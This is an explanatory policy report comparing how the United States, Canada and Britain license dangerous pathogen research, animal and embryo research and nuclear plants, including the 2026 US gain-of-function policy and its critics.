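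A "release" means that a worker has been exposed to an agent or that the agent has got past the main barriers that contain it. A needle injury, a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a safety cabinet can all count. The programme received 273 reports of releases in 2024, but only 83 came from registered institutions. The other 190 came from unregistered places such as hospital laboratories, where a technician may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench before anyone suspects what is in it.

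Diagnostic laboratories do not need a certificate for agents they discover while testing samples. They must secure the sample and report it, and usually have seven days after identifying the agent to destroy it or send it to a registered laboratory. The exemption is hard to avoid because a hospital cannot apply for permission before it knows that a patient has plague. But most of the people exposed work in these laboratories. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after releases in 2024, only 69 were at registered institutions. Nobody fell ill as a result of the releases.

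### Losing a licence

Inspectors grade faults by severity. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* ranks immediate threats to health or security as the most severe, and these can halt some or all of a laboratory's work.

If a laboratory has deep-seated problems that pose no immediate danger, it can volunteer for a corrective action plan, with deadlines and close supervision. If it declines, it normally has 30 days to fix the problems before it risks having its certificate suspended or revoked. Officials can suspend all or part of a certificate, so a problem in one building doesn't have to close another. A suspended laboratory must immediately stop using the agents, lock them up and follow instructions on what to do with them. It has 30 days to appeal to the health department, whose decision is final within the government. Officials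 can also refer a case for fines, or to the FBI if they suspect a crime.

Officials used few of their enforcement powers in 2024. No institution had its certificate suspended or revoked, one entered a corrective action plan, and officials referred one for investigation because of poor inventories and records. Far more institutions leave voluntarily than are forced out. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 gave up their registration, and each had to prove that it had destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registered institution.

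If the university wants to continue after three years, inspectors return to review every registered room and document. Staff need new FBI checks when their own approvals expire. The programme approved 21 renewals in 2024, fewer than the 77 or so expected each year if 230 institutions renewed on an even three-year cycle. More registrations may expire in other years.

### Checklists and unknown organisms

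A regulator can give every laboratory that holds a certain agent the same list of requirements, or it can assess each project's danger separately. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) classes the American programme as a checklist system, despite its two tiers. That label is slightly too simple, because each laboratory must base its security plan on a risk assessment of its own site and may replace many of the standard security measures with others at least as strong. But whether a laboratory needs a certificate depends almost entirely on the list of regulated agents.

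Checklists suit hazards that people already understand. A scientist can find out in a minute whether a bacterium is on the list, and an inspector can see whether a freezer has a lock without being an expert on the bacterium. Checklists also help experts avoid missing a step in a complicated procedure. It is less clear whether they make cheating harder. They leave laboratories less room to argue about what a rule means, but laboratories that know what inspectors will check can fix only that and neglect the rest. Unannounced visits reduce this problem.

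The disadvantage of a list is that officials have to add each danger to it, which can take years. The SARS virus caused an international epidemic in 2003, but laboratories did not have to declare their stocks of it under the programme until December 2012. Officials moved faster with hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses, which they added in November 2021, almost two years after the COVID-19 virus appeared, but they have never listed the ordinary COVID-19 virus.

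Organisms that nobody has made yet are harder to regulate with a list, because the rule on modified agents applies only if the starting material is listed. The hypothetical team that altered a poultry virus would need a certificate from the beginning if it worked with Newcastle disease virus, which was on the Department of Agriculture's list in 2024. If it started with an unlisted virus, it would not need one, even after its new strain began to infect mammalian cells. IAPS regards engineered pathogens, which the list covers least well, as the largest source of catastrophic biological risk.

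Officials could list dangerous properties instead of names, for instance by requiring a certificate for any virus likely to spread between people and kill many of them. But an inspector could not tell from the label on a vial whether a virus met that description, and experts disagree about how dangerous a virus would be before anyone has made it. Someone would have to assess each project, which takes more expertise, and scientists would find it harder to know in advance whether they needed permission. Reformers have proposed moving the American programme in this direction without success, and IAPS could not establish why. Canada combines a list with a risk assessment that also covers new organisms, whereas the United States regulates most experiments on unlisted organisms only through funding conditions, which do not bind privately funded laboratories.

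## Who decides whether a risky experiment may go ahead?

In the United States, a select agent certificate lets a laboratory hold a listed pathogen, but the decision on most individual experiments rests mainly with a committee at the researcher's institution and the agency that funds the work. Their authority comes from the conditions attached to federal grants. A scientist who ignores those conditions generally commits no crime, but both the scientist and the whole university can lose federal funding.

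### Local committees

Review of individual experiments began with genetic engineering. In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different species, because nobody knew how dangerous the resulting organisms might be. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss how to resume the work. They agreed most of it could restart if the precautions matched the estimated danger. A few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens, would have to wait.

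NIH turned these conclusions into the NIH Guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as experiments showed no sign of the feared hazards. Institutions that take NIH money for work with engineered DNA or RNA must follow the Guidelines in all such work, whoever funds it. Each institution must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, at least two of whom have no other connection with the institution.

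A scientist who wants to add a marker gene to a flu virus, for example, describes the virus, the change and the laboratory to the institution's biosafety committee. The committee checks whether the proposed containment is strict enough and whether the staff are well trained, and it can demand changes or refuse. Some low-risk experiments may start as soon as the scientist notifies the committee, while a few hazardous ones also need approval from NIH. Institutions must report serious accidents to NIH within 30 days, or immediately if someone is clearly exposed in a laboratory at biosafety level 2 or above, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. Since June 2025, institutions have had to post the minutes of committee meetings online.

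The committees mainly consider whether a laboratory can do an experiment safely. They focus much less on whether the results are worth the risk or could help an attacker. The Guidelines cover only engineered genetic material, so they would not require a team to get a committee's approval before passing a natural flu virus from ferret to ferret until it spread more easily.

### From the 2014 pause to the 2025 order

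The dispute over the H5N1 papers led federal officials to consider the purpose of experiments as well as their containment. Policies issued in 2012 and 2014 required funders and universities to look for seven kinds of worrying experiment on 15 listed agents.

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. It also commissioned a study of the risks and benefits. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from that period, lists the risks the study had to consider, including accidents, theft and the spread of such experiments to laboratories with lower safety standards.

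NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added an extra stage of review for grants to make viruses more dangerous, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reports. A health department panel reviewed only the projects that the funding agency referred to it, which amounted to a handful in the first five years. Critics suspected NIH was referring too few, but many virologists thought the system was adequate. In *Virology under the Microscope* (2023), a group of them argued that the vast majority of virology experiments could not increase a pathogen's pandemic potential, and that the few that could were already under stringent oversight.

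The Biden administration replaced these policies in May 2024 with a single policy covering more experiments. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) found unusual agreement about it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus and complained only that the government would tell the public too little about the research it reviewed. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had warned against impeding useful research, also largely favoured it, though she thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

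The 2024 policy took effect on 6 May 2025 and lasted about a day, so nobody found out how it would work in practice. The evening before, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House science office to replace it within 120 days. On 7 May NIH dropped the policy and stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to its *Implementation Update*. In June it announced that it would end support for such research by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. When the University of Maine passed the notice on to its researchers, it pointed out that this included collaborations involving no NIH money. The replacement policy took more than 14 months to arrive.

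### The test in the 2026 policy

Unlike the select agent programme, the policy of 20 July 2026 defines danger by what an experiment may produce, so an experiment on an unlisted organism can also count as dangerous. The table lists the seven outcomes, with invented examples.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does more harm | A flu virus that kills more of the animals it infects |
| It disrupts immunity or makes a vaccine less effective | A measles virus that infects vaccinated people |
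| It resists useful drugs or other treatments, or evades detection | Tuberculosis bacteria that survive an antibiotic |
| It is more stable, more contagious or easier to spread | A bird flu virus that travels through the air between ferrets |
| It infects different species or tissues | A poultry virus that infects mammals |
| People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it | Wheat that a fungus can infect more easily |
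| An eradicated or extinct agent exists again | Smallpox virus rebuilt from synthetic DNA |

The first outcome includes making mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Nobody has made a mirror organism yet, but some biologists fear that one could evade the defences of every living thing.

An experiment must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The United States Government's examples are a surge of patients that stops hospitals from working properly and restrictions on trade in an important farm product. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both parts of the definition, but they may fund research in the broader "potential" category after independent review.

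Suppose a scientist wants to grow tuberculosis bacteria that resist a new antibiotic, to learn which mutations would defeat the drug. She is clearly seeking the third outcome, so the decision depends on whether her bacteria could do serious harm to society. She might reasonably conclude that they couldn't, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and other antibiotics would probably still work. The experiment would then need no special review. But a cautious university lawyer might conclude that they could, which would make the experiment ineligible for federal money. The "potential" category hardly helps her, because she intends to produce resistance.

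### Who has to agree

As in the poultry virus example, the scientist first judges the risk in writing, and a university review committee helps her if she thinks the project might be dangerous. The committee's members must be experts in the life sciences and have no stake in the project. The government encourages universities to include local residents but does not require it, so this committee may have fewer outsiders than a biosafety committee. The university also appoints an official contact, who certifies every application for federal funds.

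The funding agency then checks the researcher's statement and can classify the project as risky even if she did not. If the agency wants to fund a potentially dangerous project, she and the committee must write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must change the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research. She cannot get approval to make a dangerous strain by promising to keep it in a better laboratory. This is a major change from the 2017 system, which allowed agencies to fund such work if reviewers accepted the safeguards.

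A single independent body for the whole government then reviews the plan. Its members come from fields including microbiology, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics, and the government must publish their names. Intelligence agencies may contribute information. The body is independent of the particular funder but hardly of the government, since the funding agencies set it up and officials sit on it. It makes a recommendation, and the agency decides. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. In a declared health or farming emergency, or for national security, the head of an agency may ask for a review within 30 days instead of the usual 90.

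After the grant arrives, the university committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan. She must also keep reassessing the work herself, in case she has to halt it and report an unexpected danger.

If a researcher breaks the rules, agencies can withdraw her current grants and bar her from federal life-science funding for up to five years. They can penalise her university in the same way. She can incur the penalty by failing to recognise an unexpected danger as well as by lying. Recipients must also confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud law that lets whistleblowers bring cases themselves and lets courts award the government three times its losses, so a false statement on a form could cost a university far more than the grant.

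The independent body can audit at most a quarter of the statements that report no danger, and it could choose to audit far fewer.

### Waiting for the rules

The policy takes effect in stages. Funding agencies had until 18 October 2026 (90 days) to set up the independent body, and universities have until 16 January 2027 (180 days) to appoint their committees and contacts. The deadline for agencies to publish detailed guidance is less clear, because the policy's introduction allows 180 days and its timetable allows 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November. This explains why CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the start. Other sources, including Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*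 (2026), written for a federation of scientific societies, count from the policy's release on 28 July, which makes every deadline eight days later.

NIH had promised to lift the suspension of existing projects once the guidance and the review body were both in place. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy under future changes, with a note advising researchers to watch for guidance. According to the list, the projects NIH had flagged were still paused. NIH had dropped the 2024 policy a year and a half earlier, and scientists with suspended grants still had no procedure for getting a decision.

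### The case for the policy and the objections

HHS, the federal health department, argues that the government has a duty not to pay for research that could endanger the public, and that a short list of pathogens is a poor way to identify such research. NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) stresses in *Announcement* that the policy contains the first explicit federal ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. He also wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that funders would no longer evaluate their own work, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* article.

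His point about funders is strong. An agency that has chosen a project for its scientific promise has a reason to play down the danger, and under the 2017 system the same agency decided what the reviewers would see. His point also answers a critic in Infection Control Today (2026) who asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

The main objections concern the definition. ASM (2026), the professional society of American microbiologists, accepts the need for strong oversight but says that the categories are too broad, the penalties are high, and the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should spend money on safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease.

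Lipsitch, now at Stanford, no longer gives an A minus. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying the results could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. She also points out that scientists often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it.

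The suspended grants partly support the critics. NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, and about half of them involved tuberculosis, which few experts regard as a likely cause of a dangerous outbreak. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. In July 2025 ASM (2025) wrote to Bhattacharya on behalf of 40 organisations to protest that the suspensions were delaying treatments and diagnostic tests. But NIH chose these projects before the July policy existed. The new policy excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, and it requires that the consequences for society be serious. If NIH applies both conditions carefully, it should release many of the tuberculosis grants. Gronvall's suspicion will look more reasonable if it does not.

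Biosafety Now's *Sun goes down on dangerous Gain of Folly research* reports that many campaigners for tighter control had feared a definition broad enough to hurt American biomedicine, but found the seven outcomes in the 2025 order narrow enough to avoid this. The outcomes are narrow only if officials take the condition about consequences seriously. Otherwise they could cover routine work, such as giving bacteria resistance to an antibiotic so that microbiologists can pick out the ones they have altered.

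The rarer dangerous research is, the more harmless research a loose definition could catch by comparison. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) found nearly 20,100 papers that mentioned "gain of function" in the title or abstract. After computer and human checks, they judged 145 of them, or about 0.7%, dangerous. This count misses dangerous research described in other words. Still, a reviewer who wrongly flagged one in fifty of the harmless papers would flag about 400, nearly three times the number of dangerous ones.

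The penalties may also distort scientists' choices. Declaring a harmless project risks a delay of several months, but failing to declare a dangerous one risks five years without funding, so many researchers will declare too much or choose a safer subject. Excessive declarations would bring doubtful cases to the review body but could also overwhelm it. Research that nobody proposes is harder to measure, since annual reports will not list it.

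### The draft biosafety policy

NIH also wants to replace the Guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, contains a draft that would cover all laboratory research involving biohazards, including toxins, prions and natural pathogens that cause human disease. The ferret experiment with an unmodified flu virus would need a biosafety committee's approval. The rules would apply to every such project at an institution that receives any NIH funding, regardless of who funds the project.

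Institutions currently register their committees with NIH. Under the draft, they would instead submit a written assurance that they will comply, with information about their procedures, and would need NIH's approval every four years. Since NIH could refuse, this would be closer to a licence than to registration, although an institution that wanted no NIH money could still ignore the requirement.

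The draft would loosen control over less dangerous work. One or a few committee members could approve certain experiments on the committee's behalf, including some with well-understood cell lines or natural microbes that cause only moderate disease. Committees would also gain some power to lower containment levels without asking NIH. The draft would not apply to genetically modified plants, which the Guidelines cover, according to NIH's (2026) comparison of the two sets of rules.

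Institutions would no longer report minor accidents to NIH. They would handle a scratch from a laboratory mouse themselves, for example, unless the worker needed treatment for a specific infection. But they would have to publish reports of all incidents, even minor ones, on their websites. Now the public can usually get such reports only by requesting them under the Freedom of Information Act.

The public comment period closed on 19 October, and NIH was still considering the draft in late November. The rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

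### Research without federal money

Even if both policies work as intended, their force depends on who receives federal funds. The July policy creates four different situations.

| Research | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Laboratory work with a federal grant | The ban on dangerous research and independent review of potentially dangerous research |
| Privately funded work at a university that also receives federal life-science funds | The university must identify dangerous and potentially dangerous projects and report them to its main federal funder each year |
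| Work at a company or institute with no federal funds | Nothing, though ignoring the policy may count against it if it later seeks federal money or contracts |
| Federally funded work done entirely on computers | No ban or independent review, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern" |

In the second case, the government now learns about the project, but the ban does not apply. The government only encourages the university to prevent dangerous work that private donors pay for. A company in the third case needs no federal permission to make an unlisted virus more contagious and does not have to tell anyone. The 2025 order called for a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" such research, but the July policy leaves the subject to a working group of officials.

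Because the policy exempts computational work, a federally funded team may use AI to design a new virus, and the policy applies only once a proposal includes plans to make it. This exemption is reasonable if building a virus remains much harder than designing one, but less so if a stolen or published design saves an attacker most of the work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that another group of officials will monitor developments in AI and biology.

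Suppliers of synthetic DNA can check what their customers order and so stop some people from turning a design into an organism. From 13 July 2027, researchers with federal grants must buy from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School. This is another funding condition, so a private buyer may still use other suppliers. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, joined scientists in asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

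Local governments can also make rules that apply to everyone. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, required all genetic engineering in the city to follow the NIH Guidelines, regardless of who funded it. The city later introduced permits, and many biotechnology companies settled there even though they needed permits too.

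## How do other countries and other fields license dangerous work?

The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) bars anyone from knowingly making, handling, storing or transferring a dangerous human pathogen without a licence from the health minister. The rule applies whoever pays for the work, so Canada doesn't have the American gap for privately funded research. Britain licenses experiments on animals and human embryos, and the United States licenses both nuclear plants and the people who run them. These systems differ mainly in whether they license an institution, a person, a single project or all three.

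### Canada's laboratory licences

Canadian law sorts pathogens into risk groups by the danger they pose to an infected person and to the wider public. Those in Risk Group 1, the least dangerous, need no licence. The licence counts in the table come from *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025).

| Risk group | Danger to the individual | Danger to the public | Example | Longest licence | Active licences, 2024 |
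|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Moderate | Low | Disease-causing *E. coli* | 5 years | 975 |
| 3 | High | Low | Anthrax | 3 years (5 for prions) | 71 |
| 4 | High | High | Ebola virus | 1 year | 2 |

Another four licences covered security-sensitive agents. The holders include universities, hospitals, government laboratories and private companies, and the law also applies to "do-it-yourself" biologists who experiment outside any institution. It covers food manufacturers too if they use pathogens in quality control, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026). Some diagnostic laboratories that do not grow the organisms they test for are exempt.

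Canada requires a licence for any microbe dangerous enough for Risk Group 2, 3 or 4, even if it is synthetic or missing from the government's published registry of pathogens. IAPS considers this system better than the American one at dealing with engineered pathogens, though far from perfect. Somebody must still recognise that a new organism is dangerous, and the ban on unlicensed work covers only people who act knowingly.

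To get a licence, an applicant must satisfy the minister that the work poses no undue risk to the public. The applicant appoints a biological safety officer, who must understand both the microbiology and the law. The officer checks the application, arranges training, inspects the laboratory and deals with the government. The Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) added requirements that the officer live in Canada and that any licensed organisation be formed there. It also provides for laboratories with the most sensitive agents to disclose foreign funding and control.

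Applicants who intend to do research must also write a plan for administrative oversight. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Plan for Administrative Oversight for Pathogens and Toxins in a Research Setting* lists ten things the plan must explain, including who is responsible for safety, which senior manager will speak up for it, which people and rooms the plan covers, and how the institution identifies, assesses and controls risks. Dual-use research needs particular attention. The first question in the agency's decision tree is whether a project would make a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat. If not, the next is whether anyone could misuse the knowledge or technology the project produces, so an institution can flag a dangerous method even when no dangerous organism results.

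An applicant must submit a plan to get a licence, but the agency does not delay the licence if the plan is incomplete or poor. It helps the applicant improve the plan later. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act and Regulations Framework* (2022) reports that the compliance rate for these plans rose from 40% in 2017–18 to 70% in 2019–20.

The Canadian government does not routinely approve individual experiments. Under the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015), a scientist who intends to make a pathogen more virulent, more contagious or more resistant to treatment must notify the licence holder and the safety officer in writing. The notice stays inside the institution. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and demand information. Even so, Canadian officials have less say over a particular experiment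 than American funders have under the July 2026 policy, though Canada's rules apply to many more laboratories.

If the team with the invented poultry virus worked under a Canadian licence and unexpectedly found that its new strain could cause serious disease in people, it would have to tell the safety officer without delay, and the officer would have to tell the minister. Unless the licence already covered such a strain, the team would have 30 days to destroy it or move it to a laboratory allowed to hold it.

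### Clearances, inspections and penalties in Canada

In Canada, anyone who enters an area with the most sensitive pathogens or toxins needs a federal security clearance or an escort. Applicants supply fingerprints, five years of addresses and employers, details of long trips abroad, and information about their spouse and recent former partners. The government then checks criminal records, police intelligence and credit history, and gets an assessment from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service.

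Canadian officials weigh everything they find, including whether somebody could induce the applicant to commit a harmful act, whereas the American programme relies mostly on a fixed list of grounds for refusal. The Canadian approach gives officials more room to act on a worrying pattern, but also to make mistakes. A person they turn down can ask them to reconsider, but otherwise cannot apply again for five years and may not enter the area even with an escort. A clearance lasts at most five years. Its holder may escort only one person at a time and must stay in the same room as that person.

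Most staff in Canada's licensed laboratories work only with Risk Group 2 organisms and undergo no federal check. In March 2019, the country had 986 licences, but only 439 people held clearances, according to the agency's Centre for Biosecurity.

Canadian federal inspectors can enter a laboratory at any reasonable time, take samples, seize equipment and order changes at the licence holder's expense. They need consent or a warrant to enter a hobbyist's home. They can also inspect remotely if the person in charge knows they are doing so. They visit laboratories with Risk Group 3 or 4 pathogens at least once during each licence. In 2022 they had enough staff to inspect only 6% of Risk Group 2 licences a year, so inspecting them all would take more than 16 years. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Biosecurity Program 2019-2020 to 2024-2025* (2026) found that the programme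 still depended on temporary funding for some of its core work.

Licence holders must promptly report escapes, infections and missing samples. Prosecutors cannot use such a report against the person who made it, unless that person lied or recklessly disregarded other people's safety. This protection matters because inspectors rarely visit most laboratories.

The Government of Canada can suspend or revoke a licence, but must normally hear the holder's side first and then wait 31 days. The holder can ask for a review by three experts. The minister picks one, the holder picks another, and those two choose the third. Work may continue during the review, subject to any safety measures the minister orders. If the danger is serious and imminent, the minister can skip these steps and stop the work at once by telling the holder orally.

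In Canada, unlicensed work with a Risk Group 2 pathogen can bring a fine of up to C$250,000 and up to six months in prison. For more dangerous agents, the maximum is C$1 million and five years. The government can also prosecute managers who went along with an offence. Someone who deliberately releases a pathogen that is likely to kill can go to prison for life.

### Three licences for one mouse

Britain has licensed people who experiment on animals since 1876. The current law, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, covers living vertebrates, as well as octopuses and their relatives. It applies to any scientific procedure that may cause at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as a competent vet causes by inserting a needle. Carrying out such a procedure in Great Britain requires three licences from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

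- The personal licence covers the individual. Applicants take a course on the law, ethics, animal care and the techniques they will use, and work under supervision until they are competent.
- The project licence covers a programme of work for up to five years. It specifies the purpose, the species, the procedures and the greatest suffering they may cause. Applicants must explain why they cannot use a method without animals, use fewer animals or cause less suffering. Officials then weigh the expected harm against the likely benefits.
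- The establishment licence covers the university or company. The holder must provide suitable premises, a vet and staff responsible for the animals' daily care. It must also run an ethical review body, which considers projects before they go to the Home Office.

A surgeon with a personal licence may operate on a mouse only if a project licence allows that operation, and normally only in a building with an establishment licence. Having three separate licences also shows who is to blame when something goes wrong. If a mouse suffers because someone botched an injection, the personal licence holder is probably at fault. If researchers let a tumour grow beyond the agreed size, the head of the project is responsible. If a cage floods, the responsibility usually falls on the establishment.

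In recent years the Home Office has overseen more than 100 establishments, roughly 2,000 projects and well over 10,000 licensed people. These people carried out about 2.64 million procedures in 2024. A little over half were experiments, and the rest involved breeding genetically altered animals.

The Home Office employs its own inspectors, who can arrive unannounced. Since 2021 they have relied more on audits of an establishment's management and less on regular visits to the animals. Establishments report many breaches themselves, and inspectors deal with most breaches through written advice, reprimands or retraining. The Home Office can also suspend or revoke any of the three licences. Carrying out an unlicensed procedure is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years, though prosecutions are very rare.

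Project licences work fairly well for animal research because officials, unlike reviewers of pathogen research, can usually predict the harm. They know roughly what an operation does to a mouse, and the application states how many mice the project will use.

### Nuclear plants and their operators

An American nuclear power plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The licence traditionally lasts 40 years and can be renewed for up to 20 years at a time. The company has to submit a detailed analysis showing that the reactor can withstand a range of accidents. It then needs the NRC's approval to change the plant's technical operating limits.

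Reactor operators, who work the controls, and senior operators, who direct the work, need licences too. Each licence is for a particular plant and ends if the holder leaves the company. A candidate must first complete the company's training and pass a medical examination, then pass a written examination, with a pass mark of 80%, and an operating test. In the test, the candidate explains or performs routine tasks and handles simulated emergencies in a replica of the control room. The company often drafts the examination, but the NRC must approve it, and NRC examiners conduct the operating test.

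An operator's licence lasts six years. During that time, operators train in cycles of no more than two years, with a written examination in each cycle, an operating test every year and a medical examination every two years. They must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. An operator who works fewer must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before taking the controls again.

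Fitness-for-duty rules apply to a much larger group, including guards and maintenance workers. Companies must carry out enough random drug and alcohol tests each year to equal half the workforce. A first positive result normally bars a worker from the plant for at least 14 days, a second bars them for five years, and trying to cheat the test bars them permanently. To limit fatigue, the rules generally prohibit people in important safety jobs from working more than 16 hours in any 24, or 72 hours in a week.

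Anybody who wants to move around the plant without an escort must pass an access check. The company verifies the person's identity and work history, checks credit and criminal records, and arranges a psychological assessment. Afterwards, colleagues must report worrying behaviour, and the company repeats the records checks at least every five years. Companies share the results, so each can see whether another plant has rejected an applicant. American laboratories with Tier 1 pathogens also assess their staff's reliability, but have more freedom to set their own standards.

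The NRC stations inspectors permanently at operating plants. It can fine a company or an individual, or order a reactor to close. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. It later fined the owner $1.25 million and also fined some of the operators. The plant stayed closed for about two years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, so some of these requirements may change.

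Examinations suit reactor operators because engineers largely agree on what to do when a pump fails. An examination would be much harder to write for a virologist whose experiment nobody has tried before, except on matters such as handling samples and reporting accidents.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. A research licence covers one project at named premises, under a named person, for up to three years. Applicants must show that the project serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as learning about miscarriage or inherited disease, and that it needs human embryos. Outside scientists review the proposal, an ethics committee must approve it, and HFEA inspectors examine the laboratory.

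The HFEA cannot license anyone to keep an embryo developing in the laboratory for more than 14 days, however good the science. The limit comes sooner if the "primitive streak", an early sign of the body's layout, appears before then. Research without a licence carries up to two years in prison, and breaking the 14-day limit carries up to ten. The HFEA can also suspend or revoke a licence.

The fixed limit makes some difficult applications easier to decide. In February 2016 the HFEA allowed Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit genes in donated human embryos to find out which ones an embryo needs in its first week. Many people feared that such research would lead to genetically edited babies. But the law already prohibited the team from placing the embryos in a womb, so the HFEA could concentrate on whether the project was worthwhile.

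Such limits become outdated, however. When Parliament adopted the 14-day limit, nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for nearly that long, but in 2016 two teams came close. In 2024 the HFEA recommended raising the limit to 28 days, which only Parliament can do. Scientists can also now use stem cells to build structures that resemble early embryos. The Act's research rules were not written for these structures, and British researchers have followed a voluntary code since 2024.

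### A proposal for the whole world

All these regimes apply only within national borders, but a virus could spread across them. *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues, 2007) describes a system, designed at the University of Maryland, that would cover government, university and company laboratories in every country.

Each country would license the scientists, students and technicians who did the relevant research. They would need suitable qualifications, training in biosecurity and a background without serious warning signs, such as a past safety violation. Their laboratories would need licences too, and officials would vet cleaners and secretaries who worked there. Independent reviewers at one of three levels would have to approve each project before it began.

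| Reviewers | Type of research | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Work that could make a normally unthreatening agent dangerous | Making an unlisted virus more contagious |
| National | Riskier work with agents already on a danger list | Turning anthrax into a powder |
| International | Work with the most dangerous known pathogens, or that could create worse ones | Experiments with smallpox |

The reviewers would include scientists, security and public health experts, and members of the public. They would consider a project's risks, its benefits and whether it was necessary.

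Steinbruner and colleagues wanted to judge an agent's danger by how easily it spreads and how badly it harms its host. A technique that could move an agent into a more dangerous category would trigger stricter review as soon as anyone recognised the possibility. Their examples of work that the international body would review included hybrids of human and bird flu viruses. Kawaoka's team made such a virus a few years later. Under the Maryland system, an international panel would have had to approve the experiment first.

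No government adopted the proposal, and none seems to have formally rejected it, so any explanation is partly inference. Steinbruner and colleagues admitted that many people would call the proposal impossible, and that reliable measurements of contagiousness and virulence did not exist even for the best-known pathogens. Without such measurements, countries would have struggled to agree on which projects belonged at which level.

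The politics were also unpromising. In 2001 the United States had blocked a plan to check compliance with the treaty that bans biological weapons, despite broad international objections. It was then spending heavily on biodefence and was unlikely to let a foreign panel veto its experiments. In June 2007 the American advisory board proposed a less demanding alternative, in which scientists would first assess their own projects and their institutions would then review them further. Later American policies kept much of that approach.

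Something close to the proposal's top level exists for one virus, smallpox. A World Health Organization committee reviews research with the live virus, which only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, are authorised to hold. This arrangement would be much harder to extend to flu viruses, which thousands of laboratories can obtain.

### The regimes compared

The table includes the two American biological regimes for comparison. A dash means the regime has no general requirement for separate permission or checks at that point.

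| Regime | Person | Institution | Project | Materials | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian pathogen law | Clearance for the most sensitive agents | Licence | Notice within the institution for riskier experiments | Licence covers possession and transfers | – |
| British animal research law | Licence | Licence | Licence | Many species must come from licensed breeders | Home Office publishes a plain-language summary of each project |
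| American nuclear power | Licence for operators, access checks for others | Licence for each plant | Approval for major changes | Licence for nuclear fuel | Limits on security information |
| British embryo research law | Named person responsible | Premises named in the licence | Licence | Donors' consent | – |
| Federal Select Agent Program | FBI check | Certificate | Approval for three kinds of experiment | Authorisation for each shipment | – |
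| American gain-of-function policy of 2026 | Lead scientist's written statement | Review committee, as a funding condition | Federal review if potentially dangerous | – | – |

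## Do these licences make research safer, and what do they cost?

Licensing has probably made theft and careless handling of dangerous pathogens less common, but nobody has measured by how much. No controlled comparison of licensed and unlicensed pathogen research appears to exist. The United States applied its rules to all laboratories at about the same time, leaving no similar group for comparison. It also greatly expanded research on the same pathogens in the same years. Serious accidents and attacks are rare, so counting them before and after licensing would prove little. The available evidence comes from enforcement records, accident reports, investigations of failures, surveys and a few studies of research output.

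### What American officials have stopped

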